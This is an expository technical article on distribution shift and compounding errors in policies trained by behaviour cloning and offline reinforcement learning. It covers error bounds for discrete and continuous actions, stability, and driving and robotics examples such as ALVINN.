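# Distribution shift and compounding errors in policies trained on fixed datasets

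## Policies, fixed datasets and the two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. For a model that sorts photographs, the shift comes from outside changes, such as a new camera, another country or a later year. For a model that acts, shift can also come from its own actions, which partly determine what it observes next. Both sources matter for robots, driverless cars, recommender systems and software agents that are trained on a fixed set of recordings and then act on their own.

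### A car that learns from recordings

Suppose engineers want a neural network to keep a car in its lane. They record a good driver on a motorway for ten hours, storing the front camera image and the steering wheel angle ten times a second. They then fit the network to these 360,000 pairs so that it outputs an angle for each image. The network is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The driver is the expert, which can be any person or program whose behaviour the policy should copy. Each run with the network steering is a rollout, in which every action affects the next observation. The number of decisions in a rollout is its horizon, T. One minute at ten decisions a second gives T = 600.

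Fitting the network to the driver's choices, as if each image were a separate exam question, goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is a recorded situation (a state), $a_j$ is what the expert did in it, $f(s_j,\theta)$ is the output of a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $M$ is the number of pairs. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the expert's action, for instance as the squared difference between two steering angles.

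Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings that also include a reward at each moment, a number that might fall as the car strays from the middle of the lane. The method looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, again without new trials. It can in principle improve on the driver by favouring the stretches of driving that earned high rewards, but it still has no evidence about actions that nobody tried. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that lower the estimated value of such actions, and points out that none of them creates evidence for outcomes absent from the data. Both ways of learning therefore depend on coverage, meaning how far the recordings include the situations and actions that matter in deployment.

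### Why ordinary supervised learning theory does not apply

The theory behind supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution. Under that assumption, a low error on held-out examples predicts a low error in use. If a photo classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the mistake does not change which photograph it receives next.

When a network trained on recordings of a driver steers a car at 20 metres a second, a heading error of half a degree carries the car sideways by about 17 centimetres every second. If the driver never strayed more than 30 centimetres from the centre, within two seconds the camera produces images unlike any in the recordings. The network is now extrapolating, so its next steering angle is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong angle takes the car further out. Compounding error is this growth of a policy's error over a rollout,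 which happens because each mistake makes later mistakes more likely or larger.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the mismatch into two formulas. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert, $\ell(s,\pi)$ the loss of policy $\pi$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi$ the average distribution of states over the T steps of a rollout in which $\pi$ itself chose the actions. Behaviour cloning minimises

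$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

while the car's performance depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The two expressions differ only in the subscript. In the upper one, the states come from the driver, and adjusting the network doesn't change them. In the lower one, $\pi$ appears twice, so every adjustment also changes the data the network should have learned from. When the response of the car and road is unknown, engineers can't compute $d_\pi$ and can only sample it by letting the policy drive. The lower problem is also non-convex even where the loss is convex, which makes the best policy hard to find.

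A held-out set of the driver's images gives an estimate of the upper quantity. This estimate only loosely constrains the lower quantity, because in the worst case the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon.

A policy's actions can also feed back into its inputs directly, without first changing the car's position on the road. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and has its own previous action among its inputs. In the recordings, a driver who has just been braking is nearly always still braking, so the network comes to rely on that input. In use, braking once by mistake then leads the car to keep braking. Relying on the previous action still gives accurate predictions on held-out recordings, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem.

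Software agents drift in a similar way. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) examined two language models trained to repair code by behaviour cloning on sessions from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took ten coding problems and ran each model 50 times. They converted the history of every session into vectors, turn by turn, and measured the distance between each student model's distribution and the expert's. The distance grew as the sessions went on. However, ten problems is a small sample, and the distance shows that the situations differ but not how many later errors result from the difference.

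### Shift from the policy and shift from the world

So far, the network has drifted on the same, unchanged motorway where the driver made the recordings. The images it sees differ from the recorded ones only because of how it steers, which is called policy-induced shift. Environment shift is a change in the world after the recordings end. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, call these endogenous and exogenous shift, respectively.

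We can separate the two kinds of shift by imagining the expert driving again, this time in the deployed world. If the images from that drive differ from the recordings, the environment has shifted. Any further difference that appears when the policy drives instead is policy-induced.

A perfect copy of the expert would cause no policy-induced shift, since $d_\pi$ would equal $d_{\pi^*}$, but it would be as exposed as any other policy to a changed world. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind therefore helps with the first kind of shift, by bringing the policy closer to the expert, but may do nothing about the second. Bo and Ghassami prove a version of this for policies that rely on noisy sensors. When the measurement process changes between training and use, a cloned policy's bias can persist however many demonstrations it learned from. Theorists have also separated the two problems.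 *Learning When to Stop* (2026) treats compounding error as the classical limit of behaviour cloning and studies a different problem, in which the policy learns offline, the test dynamics may change arbitrarily, and the policy may abstain partway through a rollout.

### Five things that can change

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts environment shifts by the part of the decision problem that changes. In its driverless car example, a new location changes the situations in which journeys begin, weather and time of day change the observations, the road surface changes how the car responds, and the destination changes what counts as success. Success can usefully be split further into rules that apply to everyone and goals specific to a particular user, giving five classes of shift: observations, layout, dynamics, rules and goals.

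Anyone using old recordings needs to know whether the recorded actions would still be right after a change. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a change as "behavioral" if the expert would act differently because of it.

When only the observations change, the recorded action is still correct. A low sun or an unfamiliar lorry in the next lane alters the image but not the correct steering angle. The robot taxonomy puts lighting, surface colour and distracting objects in this class. The problem is in how the network processes the image, and engineers can address it by editing old images while keeping the recorded actions. The *Physical AI* survey reports an example from ROSIE, an image-editing method. Its developers took 779 episodes of a robot putting cans in a drawer and replaced the drawer with a sink in the images.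 The resulting policy succeeded at a real sink in 60% of trials, compared with 0% without the edits. Recolouring a counter keeps the recorded action valid, but changing a cup's shape may make the grasp fail, so a new object belongs in this class only if the robot can handle it exactly as it handled the old one.

A changed layout is a mixed case, because the recorded action becomes wrong in absolute terms but stays right relative to the things around it. If road workers move the lane half a metre to the left, the steering angles the driver held through that bend last year now take the car over the line, but steering towards the middle of the lane is still correct. The MimicGen system, also in the *Physical AI* survey, uses this to generate training data for robots. It shifts recorded arm motions along with the object, tries them out and keeps those that succeed. It turned roughly 200 human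 demonstrations into more than 50,000.

When the dynamics shift, the right action can change even though the policy sees the same image. Ice and heavy payloads, for example, both lengthen the braking distance. A policy that sees the car run wide can partly steer back, but the recorded timing and force are wrong for the new conditions. Bo and Ghassami raise a further problem, which arises when an expert driver judges grip from how the wheels slipped a moment earlier but the recorder stores only proxies, such as temperature or whether traction control cut in. These proxies vary between vehicles and with the weather, so a clone that relies on them can make mistakes even though the driver's way of deciding has not changed.

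A new traffic law can change which action is correct without changing the image or the physics. If a legislature requires drivers to leave a wider gap beside cyclists, some of the steering that was correct when it was recorded would now be an offence. The old recordings contain no sign of the new requirement.

Changed goals also make old actions wrong, but the policy may be told the new goal. A destination is normally an input, and a policy trained on many destinations can respond to a new one. A change in taste is rarely an input, so if a reader loses interest in football, a recommender trained on last year's clicks can detect the change only from the reader's new reactions. The recommendations in its log suited the old preference.

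For offline reinforcement learning, the last three classes differ in which part of the dataset they make wrong. After a change of rules or goals, the recorded consequences of each action are still correct, and one can rescore the old episodes with new rewards. After a change of dynamics, the recorded consequences are wrong, though the reward function may still apply. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between "task generalisation", where only the reward function varies, and "dynamics generalisation", where only the dynamics do.

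### When both happen at once

In practice the two kinds of shift make each other worse. Suppose a robot arm has learned to lift a cup from a table, and a cleaner then pushes the table back five centimetres. On the first reach the fingers stop short and tip the cup. That error comes from environment shift, because the expert would have reached further. The cup now leans against the fingers, a scene that no demonstrator produced, so the policy has less relevant training data to guide its next movement. From then on, the policy's own drift enlarges the error. If the table had not moved, the same policy might have made only small errors and stayed within the situations its training data covers.

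How much errors compound depends partly on the task. A task has high recoverability if a single wrong action does little harm once the expert takes over. For example, recoverability is high if the action tips a cup over and low if it breaks the cup. A controlled system is stable if the effects of small disturbances die out over time.

*Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) offers some evidence on how the two kinds of shift interact. In its experiments, robot policies responded less well to a relocated target in some robot states than in others. A plausible reason is that the demonstrations contain few examples of some pairings of robot state and target position. The paper presents this explanation cautiously, because the test measured behaviour and not the density of the training data, and delayed actuation or lack of skill could also contribute.

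### ALVINN

Policy-induced shift appeared early in research on learned driving. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. It learned from 1,200 simulated images of the road from many positions and angles. It drove a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* that if the network learned from a human driver instead, it would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

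By 1990 the network was learning from a human driver, but a driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to steer back to it. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau created the missing views with software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. The software also corrected the steering label for each new image so that the van would head for the point the driver had been aiming at, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on. Pomerleau reported no comparison run without the extra views, so it is unknown how much they helped.

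The added views did not address environment shift. One network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, because it had learned to steer largely by the ditch. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* also describes how a four-minute training run contains few if any passing cars, so a car that passes later can cause erratic driving.

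Engineers still use the idea. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) uses depth estimates to redraw real camera images from positions the car never occupied. It reports that the flaws in the redrawn images grow with distance from the car's real position, and that a policy can learn to infer its position from the flaws. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes views up to a metre off the driver's path. After training on human logs alone, its policy still left the road or its route in 56 of 433 simulated scenes. Further training on states the policy itself had reached, a form of dataset aggregation, reduced the number to about 16.

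### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, and can establish how fast errors may grow in the worst case. It doesn't show whether a particular car or robot meets those assumptions, and the worst case may be rare. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning does very well on common imitation benchmarks, which they judged too simple to bring out the compounding seen in real robots. In an experiment, researchers can move the table, hold everything else still and attribute the failure to the move, but only for the tasks and changes they thought to try. Deployment records include changes nobody thought to try, but they mix both kinds of shift, and there is usually no second run with only one kind for comparison.

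## Proofs on error growth when actions are discrete

A discrete action is a choice from a list, such as a lane on a motorway, a button in a video game or the next word of a text. The policy either matches the expert's choice or doesn't, so its error is the share of decisions on which the two disagree. Let $\epsilon$ be that share in the situations the expert reaches, averaged over the T steps of a rollout. Engineers can estimate $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings, and a proof can use it to bound how much worse the policy performs than the expert in its own rollouts.

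### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a moment spent in the wrong lane, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a rollout. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost grows at most with the square of the horizon:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

A short proof runs the expert for T steps and records the action the policy would have taken at each one. The probabilities of disagreement at these steps average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$, and the probability of at least one disagreement is at most that sum. If there is no disagreement, the policy would have taken the same actions, reached the same situations and incurred the same cost. If there is one, we don't know what the policy does afterwards, but its total cost can exceed the expert's by at most T. The expected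 extra cost is therefore at most $T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon$.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions, although this one looks very pessimistic because it assumes that one mistake ruins every later step. Suppose a car starts at a junction and chooses between a good and a bad lane at each of 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for each choice of the bad lane. The expert always chooses the good lane. The learned policy chooses the bad lane at the junction 10% of the time, then stays in whichever lane it chose. It never leaves the bad lane because no recording shows a car there. On the expert's rollouts, the policy errs only at the junction, so $\epsilon$ is 0.1/100, or 0.001. On its own rollouts, it has a 10% chance of a total cost of 100, so its expected cost is 10, which is exactly $T^2\epsilon$.

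### The copying example

In the lane example, all the risk is in one decision. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which the risk is the same at every step, and a simple copying task reproduces its formula. A program has to output the same bit, 0 or 1, $T$ times. It has learned to repeat the previous bit, but flips it with probability $\epsilon$. In training, the previous bit is always correct, so the program is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of its outputs. In use, the program reads its own last output, so after one flip it copies the wrong bit until a second flip corrects it.

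The output at step t is wrong if the number of flips so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$. Adding this up over all steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

For a flip rate of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Horizon T | Mistakes if every input were correct | Mistakes on its own outputs | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
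|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

Over short horizons, the number of mistakes is close to half the bound, because a flip at step t can affect only the remaining steps. Over long horizons, flips correct the output about as often as they make it wrong, so half the outputs are wrong and growth becomes linear. The bound is uninformative once $T\epsilon$ reaches 1, because a rollout can contain at most T mistakes. Quadratic growth therefore applies to rollouts short enough that most contain no mistakes.

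### Recoverability and the linear bound

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only linearly in T, under two changes of assumption. They measure the error rate on the situations the policy itself reaches, written $\epsilon_\pi$ here, and they put a number on recoverability. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

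$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_\pi$$

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time, using a series of drivers in which driver k follows the policy for the first k steps and the expert for the rest. Driver 0 is the expert and driver T is the policy, so the total extra cost is the sum of the differences in expected cost between neighbouring drivers. Drivers k−1 and k reach step k in the same way and both follow the expert after it, so their costs can differ only because of the action at step k. If the policy agrees with the expert there, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most u. Each expected difference is therefore at most u times the probability of disagreement at that step, and the T differences add up to at most $uT\epsilon_\pi$.

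In the worst case, such as a robot dropping a glass on the first step, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because the expert adds no disagreements when it takes over after a wrong action. Between these extremes, u is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to get back to where it would have been. For a driver who makes ten decisions a second and can recentre a drifting car in three seconds, u is about 30, however long the journey.

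The two examples above show why the theorem needs both assumptions. In the lane example, u is 1 because an expert in the bad lane would leave it at once. But the learned policy has not learned to leave, so its error rate on its own rollouts is 10% rather than 0.1%, and the linear bound gives the same cost of 10. In the copying example, the program errs equally often on right and wrong inputs, so $\epsilon_\pi$ is still only 1%. But recoverability fails because even a perfect copier that takes over after a flip keeps copying the wrong bit, which makes u equal to T.

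Behaviour cloning keeps $\epsilon$ low but does not directly control $\epsilon_\pi$. Dataset aggregation controls $\epsilon_\pi$ directly by having the expert label situations that the policy has reached. For years, theorists thought this was why learners that can query the expert should need fewer demonstrations than learners that only have recordings.

### Counting recordings instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between the two kinds of learner is smaller than that. They state their bounds in terms of the number of recordings, n, rather than an error rate per step.

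In the simplest case, suppose training chooses from N deterministic policies, including the expert, and finds one that matches every action in all n recordings. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the chosen policy disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert rollout. By the reasoning behind the quadratic bound, the extra cost is at most $R\rho$, where R is the largest total cost a rollout can have. That older argument then replaced $\rho$ with $T\epsilon$, which is a large overestimate when disagreements cluster in a few rollouts.

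One can bound $\rho$ directly instead. A policy that disagrees somewhere in a share $\rho$ of expert rollouts matches n independent recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. With N policies on the list, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most $Ne^{-\rho n}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

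$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; R\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta$ at 5%, $\rho$ is at most 1.7%, regardless of how long each recording is. If the cost of each step can be as high as 1, R equals T and the bound on the extra cost is linear in the horizon. If the total cost is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, the bound does not depend on the horizon.

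Real training rarely matches every action, and most networks output probabilities. Foster and colleagues' main theorem therefore concerns the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which is the sum of $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ over all recorded actions. Minimising it selects the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable. For a deterministic expert, the guarantee is the same apart from constants. If optimisation misses the minimum loss by $\epsilon_{opt}$, this adds about $R\epsilon_{opt}$ to the cost, whereas a share $\epsilon_{opt}$ of wrong actions can add $RT\epsilon_{opt}$ when training merely counts errors. Part of that advantage comes from the units, because the shortfall in logarithmic loss is summed over a whole recording. A fixed shortfall at every step would bring the factor $T$ back.

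This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed while T grows. With a fixed number of recordings, longer recordings also give the learner more information. In the copying task, a program that flips 1% of its bits has about one chance in 23,000 of producing ten 100-bit recordings without a flip. A perfect copier produces them with certainty, so it has a lower logarithmic loss and will be preferred if it is on the list.

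Besides an expert on the list, this result requires a policy that shares its parameters across time steps, as nearly all networks in practice do, and a deterministic expert. If the policy learns a separate rule for each step, $\log N$ grows in proportion to $T$, the bound is quadratic again, and querying the expert does reduce it when recoverability is high. If the expert acts at random, the worst-case extra cost is of order $T\sqrt{\log N/n}$, so the number of recordings needed to bring it down to a fixed level grows with $T^2$.

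### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural-network experts in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. The horizons ranged from 50 to 500 steps. They gave each clone the same architecture as its expert, so that it could represent the expert exactly, and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at about 1 at every horizon. For a given number of recordings, the gap between clone and expert hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. On the original reward scale, a constant gap corresponds to one that grows linearly with the horizon.

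In two other tasks the gap did widen, clearly when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets and slightly when a car had to dodge obstacles on a grid. The researchers attributed this to the experts needing to be more complex at longer horizons, and found that a rough measure of complexity based on the networks' weights did rise. The explanation is plausible, but this measurement doesn't test it separately.

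The experiments support the theory where its conditions hold, which the researchers took care to ensure. They are weaker evidence that the logarithmic loss is what matters, because squared error did about as well in Walker2d and on the car task. Walker2d also fits the proofs poorly because its actions are continuous. A clone almost never reproduces such actions exactly, so counting disagreements makes little sense. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

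### When querying the expert does not help

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds even when the learner may ask the expert about every situation it reaches. For any n and T, there is a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate experts in which every learner does worse than the expert, in expectation, by at least a constant times T/n, even though u is 1.

A simple problem behaves this way. Suppose each journey has a 1/n chance of beginning on an unusual road and staying on it, and the two candidate experts differ only in how they drive there. In n journeys, a learner has about a 37% chance of never seeing that road, in which case being allowed to ask questions doesn't help. It then has to guess how the expert drives there, and a wrong guess leads to a loss of T on every journey that begins on that road.

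The result rules out a general advantage from querying the expert, but querying can still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern and the second move can make up for a bad first one. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while one that can query the expert about its own mistakes can ignore the pattern and learn the correction, which takes far fewer demonstrations. They call this example somewhat contrived, and they expect querying to help in practice for reasons that existing theory doesn't capture.

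### A noisy expert

One such reason may be that real experts make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert that follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy actions but aims to do as well as the good policy. People who make typing errors fit this description, as do language models that occasionally sample a bad word.

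In this setting, the number of recordings a learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon $T$, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $\eta$ is the slip rate per step. Sriraman and colleagues prove this with a chain of $T$ situations. Two candidate experts act identically until the last situation, where they choose differently. At every earlier step, a slip leads to a dead end. With a slip rate of 10% and $T = 100$, only about one recording in 34,000 reaches the last situation. More careful training can't fix this, because nearly all the recordings lack the information needed to tell the two experts apart.

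A learner that chooses its own actions can reach the end of the chain without making mistakes and ask the noisy expert what to do there. The expert's answer is right 95% of the time, so a few repetitions are enough to identify the right action. More generally, Sriraman and colleagues prove that when the learner knows the noise distribution, the number of rollouts it needs grows only polynomially in T. If the good policy is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread thinly enough over the actions, the learner doesn't need to know the noise distribution, and the number of rollouts doesn't depend on T.

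The exponential factor is large only when slips are frequent relative to the horizon T. At a slip rate of 0.1% and T = 100, about nine in ten recordings contain no slip, and the factor is close to 1.

The experiments used language models. In one task, a model added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the running sum. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of corrupting each step, and after its first visible error everything it wrote was random, so only about 3 in 1,000 of its recordings were free of errors. Behaviour cloning learned nothing from these recordings. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the teacher gives feedback on text the student samples from its own probabilities, also failed. A variant in which the student always wrote its most likely next word reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts.

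This noise was designed to be unusually destructive. In some runs with milder noise or shorter sums, cloning learned faster from recordings with a few errors than from clean ones, possibly because the errors showed the student situations outside the teacher's normal path. The failure of standard distillation means that training on the student's own states isn't enough if those states are too disordered for the teacher to give useful answers.

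### A network that cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the expert. Sriraman and colleagues point out two common cases where it can't: a human demonstrator who perceives more than the robot's sensors record, and a large language model whose outputs train a smaller one. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert on a share $\epsilon_{apx}$ of steps, cloning with a loss that counts errors can fall short of the expert by an extra $RT\epsilon_{apx}$, however many recordings it trains on. This term is quadratic in T when R equals T.

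The logarithmic loss doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) measures how far the distribution of a policy's complete rollouts is from the expert's. For cloning with logarithmic loss, it bounds this distance by that of the best available policy times a factor that grows roughly linearly with T.

Sriraman and colleagues' second task probably falls under this heading. In it, a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems from a teacher with one billion parameters. Even at the teacher's normal setting, which they treated as clean, every method that trained on the student's own text did substantially better than cloning. The best raised accuracy from 9% to about 40%. The student's size is a likely cause, but the experiment didn't vary it separately.

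The table shows how the worst-case bounds grow under each set of assumptions, with costs of at most 1 per step and constants omitted. The rows that start from n recordings or rollouts assume that the network can represent the expert.

| What is given | Further assumptions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states | None | $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Error rate $\epsilon_\pi$ on the policy's own states | One wrong action costs at most u | $uT\epsilon_\pi$ |
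| n clean recordings | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | $T\log N/n$ |
| n clean recordings | Random expert, shared parameters | $T\sqrt{\log N/n}$ |
| n noisy recordings | Deterministic policy beneath known noise | $T(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\log N/n$ |
| n rollouts by the learner, with noisy answers | Deterministic policy beneath limited noise | $T\log N/n$ |

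## Proofs on error growth in continuous control

The bounds for discrete actions start from the share of decisions on which the policy and the expert disagree. For real-valued actions, such as steering angles or motor torques, that share is nearly always 100%. If the driver holds the wheel at 2.3140 degrees and the network outputs 2.3139, that counts as a disagreement, although the difference hardly affects the car's path.

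### Why exact matching is out of reach

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that exact prediction can remain impossible however much data the learner has, even in a very easy learning problem. An unknown function takes a number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than its input. The learner sees the function's exact values at n random points. It can then predict new values with an error of about 1/n, but in the worst case it has zero chance of predicting a new value exactly, because the known points only narrow that value down to a small interval.

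With an error rate of 1, the quadratic bound for discrete actions is uninformative. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds if training selects a policy from a finite list that includes the expert. But smooth functions of a camera image form an infinite family, and a finite number of recordings isn't enough to identify one exactly.

Engineers can make matching possible again by rounding the actions, for instance to the nearest tenth of a degree. But rounding adds a small error at every step, and that error may grow. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy meets a probabilistic smoothness condition, so rounding doesn't remove the need for stability.

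The natural replacement for the error rate is a distance. Let $\Delta$ be the typical distance between the policy's action and the expert's, in the situations the expert reaches, added up over the rollout:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi^*}\,\|\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and we can estimate $\Delta$ from held-out recordings. Suppose that if one action changes by a small amount and the learned policy acts from then on, the total cost of the rest of the rollout changes by at most $K$ times that amount. Then the extra cost is at most $K\Delta$. $K$ resembles the recoverability constant $u$, except that the learned policy, rather than the expert, takes over after the mistake. If the learned policy keeps steering further away after a small deviation, $K$ can be exponentially large in $T$.

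### What stability means

Control theorists describe the fate of small deviations by comparing two runs of the same system. One run starts in state $s_1$ and receives actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and the other starts in $s'_1$ and receives $a'_1, a'_2, \ldots$. The system has exponential incremental stability if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

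$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\|\;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|s_1-s'_1\|\;+\;\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\,\|a_k-a'_k\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. The first term on the right is what remains of the difference in starting states, which shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ per step. The sum contains one term for every earlier difference in actions, and each term shrinks at the same rate from the step when the difference occurs. The constant $C$ allows a deviation to grow for a while before it shrinks. If both runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than $e$, their states never differ by more than $Ce/(1-\rho)$. With $C=2$, $\rho=0.9$ and $e=0.01$, this limit is 0.2 for runs of any length.

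A system can be stable in this sense on its own (in open loop) or only while someone controls it (in closed loop). A ball in a bowl is stable in open loop because it settles at the bottom even if a fixed sequence of pushes was slightly wrong. A broomstick balanced on a hand is stable only in closed loop, since it falls over unless a skilled person keeps moving their hand to correct its lean. In the closed-loop version of the definition, the expert chooses the actions and $a_k$ is a disturbance added to them.

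Neither property applies to the system under the learned policy, which is what matters in deployment. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is stable under that policy, and the policy's actions change at most $L$ times as fast as the state, then $K$ is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$, which doesn't depend on the horizon. But a learner can't check whether its policy stabilises the system if the dynamics are unknown.

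### An illustration with two coordinates

As an illustration, take an invented machine with two coordinates. The expert moves the first one around to do the task and always holds the second one, z, at zero. Each step multiplies z by 1.2 and adds the corrective action v:

$$z_{t+1}=1.2\,z_t+v_t$$

The expert would correct any deviation $z$ with $v=-0.9z$, which reduces the growth factor per step from 1.2 to 0.3. But $z$ is zero in every recording, so every recorded correction is also zero. A network that always outputs $v=0$ therefore fits the data perfectly and has no error on held-out recordings. When this network controls the system, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.006 after 10 steps, 0.24 after 30 and 9.1 after 50.

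The learner can't assume that it should push back against deviations. The same recordings would come from a machine that reverses the deviation at each step, $z_{t+1}=-1.2z_t+v_t$, with an expert who applies $v=+0.9z$. On that machine, the correction $-0.9z$ would multiply the deviation by −2.1 per step.

### Exponential growth in stable systems

This machine is unstable without its expert, and one might expect the problem to disappear in a system that is stable alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They construct a family of problems in which the system is stable both alone and under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Supervised learning works well on these problems, in that some algorithm can bring $\Delta$ down to a small value $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of recordings n grows. Yet for every learner that returns a simple policy,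 there is a problem in the family on which

$$\text{extra cost}\;\ge\; c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

A simple policy here is one whose average action is a smooth function of the current state and whose noise, if any, has the same distribution in every state. This includes ordinary deterministic networks and networks that add fixed Gaussian noise. $L$ bounds how fast the average action changes with the state, $M$ bounds how sharply the function bends, and $c$ is a constant independent of $T$ and $n$.

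The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. Halving the training error offsets the growth from only about 14 more steps, or 1.4 seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second. The base 1.05 comes from the construction, so it isn't an estimate for real robots. The second term in the braces caps the growth, and the cap is lower for policies that may react more sharply.

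The bound restricts the form of the policy but not how the learner finds it, so it applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, even when the learner knows the cost function. A second theorem shows that errors of this size occur with at least a constant probability, not just in rare cases.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two machines with states $(x,y)$, which behave identically as long as x is zero. With one choice of the construction's parameter, they are:

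| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | $1.4x+0.6y+a_x$ | $-0.9x+0.6y+a_x$ |
| Next y | $-0.6x+0.2y+a_y$ | $0.2y+a_y$ |
| Expert's $a_x$ | $-1.4x-0.6y$ | $0.9x-0.6y$ |
| Expert's $a_y$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Both machines are stable without control input, and each is also stable under its own expert, which brings x to zero in a single step. In the recordings, x is always zero, so both experts choose $a_x=-0.6y$ and $a_y=0$, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. Because this behavior is the same on both machines, a learner cannot distinguish them from the recordings, however many it has.

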